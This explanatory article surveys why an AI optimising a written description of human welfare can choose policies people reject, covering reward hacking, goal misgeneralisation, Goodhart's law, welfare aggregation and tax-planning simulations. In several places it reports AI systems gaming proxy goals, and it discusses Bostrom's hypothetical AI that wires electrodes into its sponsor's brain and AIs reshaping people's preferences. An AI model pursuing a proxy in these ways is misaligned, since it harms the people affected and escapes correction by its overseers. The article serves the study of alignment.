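# When an AI pursuing human welfare chooses policies people would reject

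## What does it mean for an AI to choose a policy that people would reject?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its older problems concerns systems that work towards human welfare. Such a system works from a description of welfare, which can leave out things people care about. The system may then choose a policy that scores well on that description but that the people affected would reject.

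Suppose a government asks an AI to set the level of social restrictions during a pandemic to keep both infections and economic losses low. The AI detects an outbreak in the daily test results and tightens the rules while hospitals are still almost empty. This serves both goals, because restrictions that start early can stay light on average. But people see restaurants closed and nobody ill, and they refuse to comply.

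The case comes from a simulation. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AIs that each day raised, lowered or kept the level of restrictions on a five-level scale. The training score counted infections and the severity of distancing but left out political cost. No real public took part, and Pan and colleagues used that cost to represent public refusal, reasoning that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest. Varun Kompella and colleagues, who built the simulator, call their work a proof of concept in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020) and warn that the simulator has many free parameters that can change its behaviour dramatically. The case helps show how the error works, but it gives no information about what a real population would tolerate.

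### Terms and notation

AI researchers use "policy" to mean a rule for what to do in each situation. Here, the rule determines what to do about the restrictions based on each day's test results. A public policy is such a rule that a government or other body adopts for a population.

The intended goal is what the people an AI serves want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified goal is what the AI's builders give it, which may be a formula, a learned score or a written document. Often it is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or each action. The AI tries to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Optimisation is the search for the policy with the highest score. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this arrangement the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objectives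 and the machine does the rest.

Sometimes the specified goal matches the intended one exactly. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. Nobody has a function like that for human welfare, so builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. A video site may care about its users' well-being, but well-being is hard to measure, so, as Pan and colleagues point out, its engineers count clicks or hours watched. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI scores well on the specified goal but does badly on the intended one.

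A few symbols make it easier to say when an error matters. Let Π be the set of policies the AI can choose from, and π any one of them. *S*(π) is the score of π by the specified goal, *I*(π) is its score by the intended goal, and *A* is the set of policies that people find acceptable. The AI picks πₛ, the policy in Π with the highest *S*(π). A specification error matters when πₛ lies outside *A*. Some invented numbers for the pandemic:

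| Policy | *S*: infections and economy | Political cost | *I*: *S* minus political cost | In *A*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict once hospitals are full | 40 | 5 | 35 | No |
| Restrict when admissions rise | 70 | 5 | 65 | Yes |
| Restrict before anyone is visibly ill | 80 | 30 | 50 | No |

The AI chooses the earliest restrictions, which score 80 against 70 but fall outside *A*. Omitting the political penalty changes the choice only because the penalty is large enough to reverse the ranking. If the penalty for acting before anyone is visibly ill were 12 instead of 30, the intended score of the earliest restrictions would be 68, still the highest of the three, so the incomplete and complete formulas would pick the same policy. Doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them would not change the choice either, since, as Van Roy notes, preferences between policies do not depend on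 scale or shift. So "specification error" here means a difference between the two goals that changes which policy ranks best. Even then, the damage may be small if people also accept the new top-ranked policy.

The table uses *I* and *A*, but nobody can observe either directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, treat the true reward function as unobservable and work with a learned approximation. In simulations, researchers avoid this problem by writing both goals themselves. Pan and colleagues needed something like *A* to test automatic detectors of bad policies, so one of the authors labelled each trained policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward relative to the others. Acceptability in that set-up means a high intended score, but real people may reject the policy that would best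 serve their own goals, for instance because they do not believe the forecast behind it.

### Four ways to end up outside the acceptable set

In the opening case, the goal is described wrongly because the formula has no term for political downsides. The usual name for this is goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a training objective that does not accurately capture people's intentions or values and leads to harm when pursued.

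A more careful description may not solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested something close to this on three simulated tasks, which were pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. They gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward function and asked it to write a reward function. They then compared how the written function and the true one ranked the same 500 simulated courses of events. The rankings often agreed no better than when the model was given no description of the reward at all. This suggests that turning a good description into a good formula is a separate step that can fail by itself, though they tested only one family of models, Gemini 3, and the result may not carry over to others.

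Even if the formula is complete, an AI trained on it can learn a different goal, because training covers only some of the situations the AI will meet later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though the specification is correct. The wrong goal leads to good performance in training, so the problem appears only in new situations. The standard example is a video game in which the AI is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level is closely correlated with collecting the coin, and the AI learns to go to the end of the level. When the coin is placed somewhere else, the AI still goes to the end, which doesn't earn the reward.

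In a pandemic version, the formula gives public anger the correct weight, but in every training run anger rose and fell with unemployment. The AI learns to keep unemployment down, and is then used where people are angry about closed schools.

In principle, we can tell a wrongly specified goal from a wrongly learned one simply by scoring the AI's chosen policy against the specified goal. If the policy scores highest and people still reject it, the specification needs work. If it scores badly, the specification may be fine and the training is suspect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can occur together. Fixing one then leaves the other in place.

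A low score could also mean that the AI is incompetent, which calls for different treatment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an AI that plans using a model of how the world changes. If the AI acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions, a better model would probably help. But if its learned goal is biased, a better model could make matters worse, because the AI would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

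The remaining two causes can arise even if the formula and the training have no faults. In one, the AI and the public want the same outcome but disagree about what will bring it about. The AI may predict a wave of infections from test data, while the public sees empty hospitals and does not expect one. Such disagreements make it hard to infer people's goals from their choices, because choices depend on both goals and predictions. Van Roy gives the example of a buyer choosing between two cars, whose decision depends partly on how well they expect each to age.

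Finally, people disagree, so there may be no single intended goal to specify. If *A* contains only the policies that everyone accepts, it can be empty, in which case someone will reject whatever the AI picks. One of the open problems Russell lists is how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

Two papers on simulated insulin dosing for patients with diabetes define the true goal in opposite ways. Pan and colleagues, with a patient of modest means in mind, used medical risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true goal. The larger models in their experiment lowered the risk by giving more insulin, but at average prices of $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more than it saved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses financial cost as the proxy and health risk as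 the true goal, so the failure is an AI that saves money at the expense of the patient's health. Both choices are reasonable, because patients differ in which goal matters more to them.

### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in a December 1959 lecture before a committee on science in the promotion of human welfare, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. In another, a machine learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival for "a nominal victory on points".

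Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People often quote the line without its condition, which is that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before the action is complete. The pandemic AI only partly meets that condition, because a government can lift restrictions next week but cannot undo the weeks people have already spent under them.

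Wiener attributed the problem to incomplete communication between two agencies foreign to each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a version that is harder to escape. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it gives helpful answers and makes money. Once it can, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, because this achieves the goal more fully and reliably.

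Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains it as carrying out a seemingly benign goal in a way that is perverse from the human point of view. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom argues that the machine would pursue the goal its makers wrote down even though it would be clever enough to know what they meant.

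That reply assumes an AI that has a fixed goal and takes whatever action best satisfies it, so the argument applies only weakly to systems that work differently. People use AI partly in the hope that it will find methods nobody had thought of, so a method is not perverse merely because its designers did not foresee it. A better test is whether people would refuse it.

Russell treats the problem as a flaw in how the whole field defines its task. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he observes that AI, like economics, statistics and control theory, studies how to achieve objectives but offers little on how to identify the ones we really want. He cites King Midas, who learned that getting what one asks for is not always good. In *If We Succeed*, he calls the standard model a mistake and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He also sees very little chance of specifying objectives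 completely and correctly outside the laboratory. This is his judgement, not a measured result, though the experiment with detailed descriptions also suggests it.

### On first sight, after living with it, or fully informed

"Would reject" can mean at least three things. People may reject a policy when it is announced, or after living with its results. Or they might reject it if they were fully informed about its consequences, whatever they think of it now.

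People may judge the same policy differently at first sight than after living with it. Midas was delighted with his wish until his food turned to gold. Bostrom's sponsor would presumably fight off the electrodes beforehand, but he would be very happy with them afterwards. People would reject the pandemic policy at first, and whether they would still reject it after a year depends on the details. Pan and colleagues found that their larger models, by acting early, kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which people might come to accept. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a version in which the AI keeps the lockdown strict even when infection rates are low, and it is hard to imagine anyone coming to accept that.

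People who judge a policy by experience know what they are judging, but the experience may have changed them. Russell asks whether a machine should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He warns that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. The electrodes are the extreme case. An AI that aims only at approval after the fact has a reason to change people's preferences as well as the policy.

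Asking what people would choose if they were fully informed deals with both Midas and the sponsor, since each would refuse in advance if he understood what was coming. But nobody can observe a fully informed public, so a person or the AI has to estimate what it would say, and that estimate depends on the estimator's own beliefs about the consequences. An AI with a badly wrong goal could also conclude that people would agree if they knew what it knows.

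The proposed remedies for specification error differ in which of these judgements they use. Systems that learn from people's comparisons of two outcomes mostly learn from first reactions. An AI that designs policies to win votes gets a mixture, because voters judge both promises and records. Keeping an AI close to existing practice relies on what people have already lived with. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before their answers are counted, is meant to bring an actual public's judgements closer to those of an informed public.

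## How do errors get into a goal that is meant to describe human welfare?

Anyone who writes down a goal for human welfare has to decide what welfare is, how to measure it, how to combine it across people, whose welfare counts, and over what period. Each question has several defensible answers, and different answers lead to different policies. So an AI can choose a policy that people would refuse even when its builders have made no technical mistake.

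### What welfare is and how to measure it

A town with money for one new programme might choose differently depending on how it defines welfare. If welfare means getting what one wants, which philosophers call preference satisfaction, cash payments look best, because each household can spend the money on its own priorities. If welfare means happiness, a mental-health clinic may do more good. If welfare consists of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge and friendship, the town might open an adult college.

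Each theory of welfare can lead an AI to a policy that people would refuse. People who have never had much may have stopped wanting more, so an AI that satisfies their present preferences may offer them very little. An AI that maximises happiness has a reason to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains, as in Bostrom's example. An objective list is the most likely to produce a policy that people refuse, since it counts some things as good for people even when they do not want them.

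Even a goal of "happiness" requires a choice about what the word means. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask what we would mean if we told an AI to "make us happy". We could mean pleasant experience or satisfaction with life as a whole. Someone caring for a sick parent may have many bad days and still think they are living as they should. An AI that judged happiness by daily mood would move the parent into a care home to spare the carer those bad days.

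The method of training may also favour one moral theory. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that this amounts to hedonistic act utilitarianism, with reward in place of pleasure. Under that theory, the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. The word "hedonistic" seems too strong, because builders can attach reward to anything, including keeping a promise. But such an AI does maximise total reward, so a large enough gain in one place can outweigh a loss in another.

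Once the builders have settled on a concept of welfare, they need a way to measure it numerically. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives two measures that public bodies already use. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which counts years of life saved and gives less weight to years in poor health.

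Suppose a road-safety scheme would save 20 young people, each with 50 years left at a quality of 0.9. For the same money, cleaner air would save 100 old people, each with 5 years left at a quality of 0.7. Valuing every life equally favours cleaner air, by 100 to 20, but counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) favours road safety, by 900 to 350.

### Adding people up

A social welfare function combines everybody's welfare into one score for each policy, and the policy with the highest score counts as best for society. Korinek and Balwit describe two common ones. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the person who is worst off.

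Suppose three groups of equal size each have a welfare of 5, and a government can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| A | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 6.5 |

Policy A has the highest sum, and C does the most for the worst-off. If each group votes for whichever policy gives it more welfare, B beats A because groups 2 and 3 prefer it, and beats C because groups 1 and 2 prefer it. So an AI that maximises the sum and an AI that protects the worst-off would each choose a policy that a majority would reject in favour of B.

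People have much more reason to complain about A than about C. A would lose even to making no change, because it leaves two of the three groups worse off. C makes everybody better off, and groups 1 and 2 reject it only because each would get half a point more under B.

If the government could transfer welfare between groups as it transfers money, it could adopt A and share out the gains. Each group would then have 8, which all three would prefer to B or C. But the sum is 24 with or without sharing, so an AI that maximises the sum has no reason to share.

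Majority voting ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose, and it doesn't always produce a winner. Korinek and Balwit cite Condorcet's 1785 observation that majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems in general, unless one person decides everything. Eckersley thinks this result may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Adding up everyone's welfare makes that comparison, so it always gives an answer.

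### Whose welfare, and for how long

An AI that worked only for group 1 would also choose A. Korinek and Balwit call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a system to keep people using a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants at other people's expense, and social alignment has failed.

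A better description of Mark's wishes would help only if he was dismayed. If he does not care, the pressure has to come from laws, markets or social norms. Korinek and Balwit warn that even an altruist becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants or fail to notice when that changes.

They do not expect society to agree on a complete ranking of policies. As a practical standard, they propose that an AI should always follow the rankings on which people generally agree. People often write such agreement down as rights, which protect certain things and leave the rest open. The standard settles more choices when it requires less agreement. In the three-group example, everyone prefers B and C to no change, so if agreement has to be unanimous, the AI must not leave things as they are. But it may still choose A, because group 1 likes A best. If agreement between two of the three groups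 is enough, the ranking is complete and B comes first.

The goal also needs a time limit or a rate at which later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same benefit today. An AI that uses this rate may reject a sea wall that the residents' grandchildren would badly want.

### Weights, measures, scope and omissions

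The builders may include all the right things but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a higher speed limit would save drivers 2 million hours a year and cause 5 more deaths. An AI will recommend the higher limit only if it treats one death as equal to less than 400,000 hours of travel, so a wrong weight can reverse the recommendation.

In other cases the formula has the right concept but the wrong measure. Suppose an AI has to put a waste incinerator where it will do the least harm to people's health, and it measures harm by what residents would pay to avoid the smoke. Poor residents can afford to pay less, so the AI puts the incinerator next to them, even if the smoke would make them just as ill as richer residents.

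A formula with good weights and good measures can still have too narrow a scope. For example, if a city tells its AI to reduce traffic noise for residents, the AI might send lorries through a village just outside the city boundary. The scope can also be too short in time, as when a five-year goal leads the AI to put off repairs until the sixth year. Pan and colleagues tested errors in weights, measures and scope in simulations, mainly to find out what happens as the AI becomes more capable.

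Sometimes the formula leaves out something people care about, as the pandemic formula left out political cost. Consent and fair procedure are easy to leave out because they are not outcomes. Suppose an AI works out that moving a village off a flood plain would make nearly everyone there safer and richer, and the government moves the village without asking. The villagers might have agreed if asked, but they object to how the government made the decision, which a formula that scores only outcomes does not measure.

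Korinek and Balwit make this point about social welfare functions in general. These functions, as commonly used, score consequences and can miss deontological considerations, meaning duties and rights that hold whatever the results. Builders can add a penalty for acting without consent, but the right size is hard to set, and a large enough gain elsewhere would still outweigh the penalty and justify the forced move. If people see consent as a condition, the builders should remove policies without it from Π, the set the AI can choose from, instead of lowering those policies' scores.

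### Can any fixed formula avoid all of this?

With enough care, perhaps somebody could write a formula that never ranks an unacceptable outcome first. Eckersley argues that nobody can. He relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest one he uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and can be put in numbers. In this example, any welfare above 0 means a life worth living:

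| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | A million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, plus a vast number of extra people at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in R, all at 3 |

Q seems at least as good as P, because the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q if there are enough extra people, because it replaces a huge inequality with perfect equality and makes almost everyone better off. S is better than R, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off. But P seems at least as good as S, because a million very happy people seem at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Together, these four judgments imply that P is better than itself.

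No complete and consistent ranking of populations respects all four comparisons. A formula that scores every population produces such a ranking, so it must contradict at least one of the comparisons.

Rejecting one of the comparisons makes a fixed formula possible again. Maximising total welfare means rejecting the comparison of P with S and accepting what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that the vast population at 3 is better than the million at 100. Maximising average welfare means rejecting the comparison of Q with P, because the extra people lower the average even though nobody who was already there has lost anything. In each case, people who still hold the rejected view will object to some of the AI's choices.

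Some philosophers defend the Repugnant Conclusion, and if they are right, this theorem gives no reason to avoid a fixed formula. Eckersley replies that there is too much uncertainty, and too little political consensus, about which of these views to give up. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into an AI now. He also thinks that learning the formula from people's choices doesn't help if the AI still learns a complete ranking.

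He proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some comparisons open. In the example, at least two of the four have to stay open, because if only one did, the other three would determine it. An AI can also give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more, or 1/*n* for a circle of *n* comparisons.

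An AI that cannot rank two options still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests it might ask for human supervision, search for a clearly better option or do nothing, though he admits none of his suggestions is ideal. In an emergency, people may also reject a decision to do nothing.

The proof is about choices that change how many people will exist, such as long-term climate policy. It does not show a problem with ranking tax schedules for a fixed population. In the three-group example, both the sum and the worst-off rule are consistent, and people reject the resulting policies for other reasons. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts are likely between almost any competing goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Researchers have found some impossibility results about fairness, but he offers no general proof.

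### An AI that sets taxes

The effect of the choice of formula is easier to see with income tax, because the population stays the same. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an AI planner to set tax rates in a small simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and earn coins by building houses. Some earn up to three times as much per house as others. Each run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The government shares the revenue equally among the workers.

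Each worker learns to get the most utility for itself under the current taxes, where utility rises with coins and falls with labour. The planner learns which taxes lead to the highest social welfare once the workers have responded. Training both is unstable because whenever one changes its behaviour, the best choice for the other changes too. Workers who faced high taxes early on could also learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes at first, then under random taxes, and only then let the planner optimise.

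The planner used one of two social welfare functions. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, sets out both in full. One is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with weights proportional to 1/income, so poorer workers count for more. The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 1) × Gini, where *N* is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

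Both functions give weight to the poor, but they can still rank options differently. In the three-group example, if we treat welfare points as coins and ignore labour, the weighted average is highest for B (5.3 for A, 6.6 for B and 6.5 for C), while equality times productivity is highest for C (12 for A, 19 for B and 19.5 for C).

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three other systems, which were no taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula derives the best rates from the distribution of incomes and from elasticity, meaning how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In a simpler economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner found almost the same schedule. In the economy with trading it did better than the formula:

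| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of utilities | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers gave the Saez formula a fairly generous test by searching for the elasticity that made it perform best. The best value was about 3, while an ordinary statistical estimate from the simulated tax data gave 0.87. Part of the gap comes from trade. When the planner taxed the most skilled builder more heavily, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold those materials lost income too. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it treats each person's response as independent.

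Changing the social welfare function changed which existing tax system looked better, even though the workers and the economy stayed the same. The Saez tax always beat the US federal tax on the weighted average, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The planner's own tax schedules were similar under both functions with four workers but differed with ten, when rates were lower overall if the goal was equality times productivity.

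The period also involved a choice about how much future welfare counts, hidden in what looks like a technical setting. The training settings in the 2021 version include a discount factor of 0.998 per step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, an increase in welfare on the last step therefore counts for about 14% as much as the same increase on the first.

None of the simulated workers could vote on the taxes, and real people might well have objected. In the simulation with four workers, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for anyone to explain such schedules intuitively. A government would find it hard to defend a tax it could not explain, and neither social welfare function includes a term for this difficulty. The researchers say their conclusions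 are not meant for the real world.

Researchers have since extended the same approach from taxes to Covid-19, looking for a policy with few deaths and no undue fall in employment. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI methods for designing social rules, describes this follow-up and adds that results of this kind are only as good as the simulated model. The follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies.

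### Simulated taxpayers made from language models

More recent work replaces the simple workers, the planner or both with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez formula, by increasing equality without much loss of productivity. Which outcome counts as best again depends on how the researchers scored them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the original AI Economist, whose welfare ranking depends on the social welfare function and on people not behaving in ways the simulation left out. For example, the original workers couldn't hide income from the planner.

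*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers, with skills drawn from US census data. A language model played each worker from a short biography and chose how many hours to work, while another model, the planner, set the tax rates. When tax years were long enough for the workers to adapt, the planner reached about 90% of the best achievable welfare. It is unclear how much the planner gained over Saez's tax formula, because the abstract reports an improvement but the list of contributions describes the result as similar.

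Their social welfare function divides each worker's utility by the worker's income before tax, again so that the poor count for more. As written, the score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. A worker who earns 100 and has a utility of 100 adds 1 to the score. If high taxes lead that worker to earn only 50, and government payments keep their utility at 80, the worker adds 1.6. Karten and colleagues report that the total amount of work held steady, so their planner does not seem to have exploited this, but a planner that searched harder might.

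One version of the experiment adds something new on rejection by giving the workers opinions about the tax. Each worker judges whether it is satisfied, and loses utility if it isn't. One simulated entrepreneur, who had been told that high taxes feel like a punishment for success, accepted a schedule because it let him keep 68% of his next dollar and he wanted at least 65%. In another version, the workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner, which is closer to training an AI on votes instead of a formula. With these additions, refusal at least affects the score. But the opinions come from a language model playing an entrepreneur, and an actual entrepreneur might want to keep more.

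## Why can pursuing a nearly right goal more effectively make people worse off?

An AI that searches harder finds policies that score higher on its specified goal. If the goal is nearly right, people often benefit at first as the score rises. But the score can keep rising after people have started to become worse off, so a goal that worked well with a weak AI may do harm when a stronger AI pursues it.

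### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

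Suppose a government wants children to learn more, and an AI picks whichever of a thousand teaching programmes scored highest in a pilot. Each score is part real effect and part luck, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If real effects and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a programme that scored 10 points above average is that its real effect is 5 points above average.

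Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect, and they think no inexact measure can avoid it. It is fairly mild, because choosing higher scores still helps. A programme that scored 20 points above average would probably turn out to be about 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this effect seems the easiest of the four to overcome, because one can estimate how much of the score is luck and correct for it.

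This reassurance holds only if very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of the law. But if enormous errors are more likely than enormous real effects, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Among those options, a higher score is then associated with a lower real value.

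The extremal effect occurs when optimisation takes the AI outside the range where anyone has checked the measure. School records might show that children who do more homework learn more, but include no child who does more than two hours a night. An AI that maximises homework would set six hours a night, where the link between homework and learning is untested.

The causal effect occurs when changing a measure doesn't change what it measures. Children who learn more get better marks, but raising a child's marks doesn't teach the child anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. If a model learns to score well only by making its answers longer, the answers don't improve.

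Finally, in the adversarial effect, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when an AI's goal leaves out something people value. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the AI changes the world step by step to score higher on that goal.

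Their example is a website that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their intended goal is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easier to measure than well-being, so they specify the sum of those two as the goal.

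Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the AI raises revenue and engagement equally, the site passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Specified goal | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
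| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Until all four attributes reach 5, the AI does what its designers hoped. At the start, giving up 0.1 of diversity frees enough resources to add about 0.55 to revenue, which is a good trade. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, giving up another 0.1 of diversity adds only about 0.014 to revenue. The AI still makes the trade because diversity is not part of its goal. The final step raises the specified goal by 1% and lowers the intended goal by nearly 12%.

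Designers who watched only the first half would have seen a real improvement with every rise in the score. They might well conclude that the site needed a stronger AI.

In this example, weighting the attributes wrongly does much less damage than leaving some out. Suppose the specified goal includes all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement twice as much as the other two. The AI then brings revenue and engagement to 6.3 each and the other two to 3.2 each, for a total of 19.0. This is slightly below the best possible total of 20 but well above the site's starting total of 16, and further optimisation does not lower it.

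Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. Theorem 1 shows that every attribute omitted from the specified goal ends at its lowest possible level, under these assumptions: the goal's score changes without jumps and rises with every attribute the goal mentions, every attribute uses up resources, and the AI's optimisation settles at a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the goal mentions. This would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

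They point out that this result may be harmless. If a law kept the website's diversity and well-being from falling below 4, optimisation would end with a total of 19.7, still above where it started.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of welfare, however low, the set of achievable states at least that good must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction within the set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal of the same kind will eventually bring welfare down to any given level or below, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

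The proof starts with the set of states in which welfare is at least the chosen level. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest specified score. Lowering an omitted attribute further in that state frees resources to raise one that the score includes. The resulting state has a higher score than any state that meets the chosen level. An AI that keeps raising its score will eventually pass the highest score compatible with that level, and welfare must then be below that level.

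The website example cannot show an unlimited loss, because squares are never negative, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. For a simpler case that can, suppose that earning *r* units of revenue lowers well-being by *r*² units, and people care about the sum of revenue and well-being, *r* − *r*². The best choice is *r* = 0.5, which gives 0.25. At *r* = 10 the sum is −90, and at *r* = 100 it is −9,900. An AI that counts only revenue will keep raising *r* until well-being cannot fall any further.

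The converse of the theorem also holds. If the set is not compact, there is some incomplete goal that an AI can pursue as far as possible while welfare keeps returning to the chosen level. For instance, if people value two goods equally and can always exchange them one for one, moving resources from one to the other never changes the total. Unlimited harm requires trades that get worse as they continue. Such trades are common because people usually get less from the tenth unit of something than from the first, and the tenth is often harder to produce.

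The theorems don't estimate how long "eventually" is, and it could be a long time. They also assume that the AI never stops and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies either drop one of these assumptions or limit how much the AI can affect things its goal leaves out.

### How rarely a simplified goal is safe

An AI with a narrow job could have a simple goal if some omissions were harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard for this. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. A proxy may still rank two policies as equal when people care about the difference, because a tie does not count as a reversal. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward.

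The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. The robot has eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If the specified goal, or proxy, gives points only for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the owner's goal, so it is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 point to the owner, to cleaning both other rooms, worth 2.

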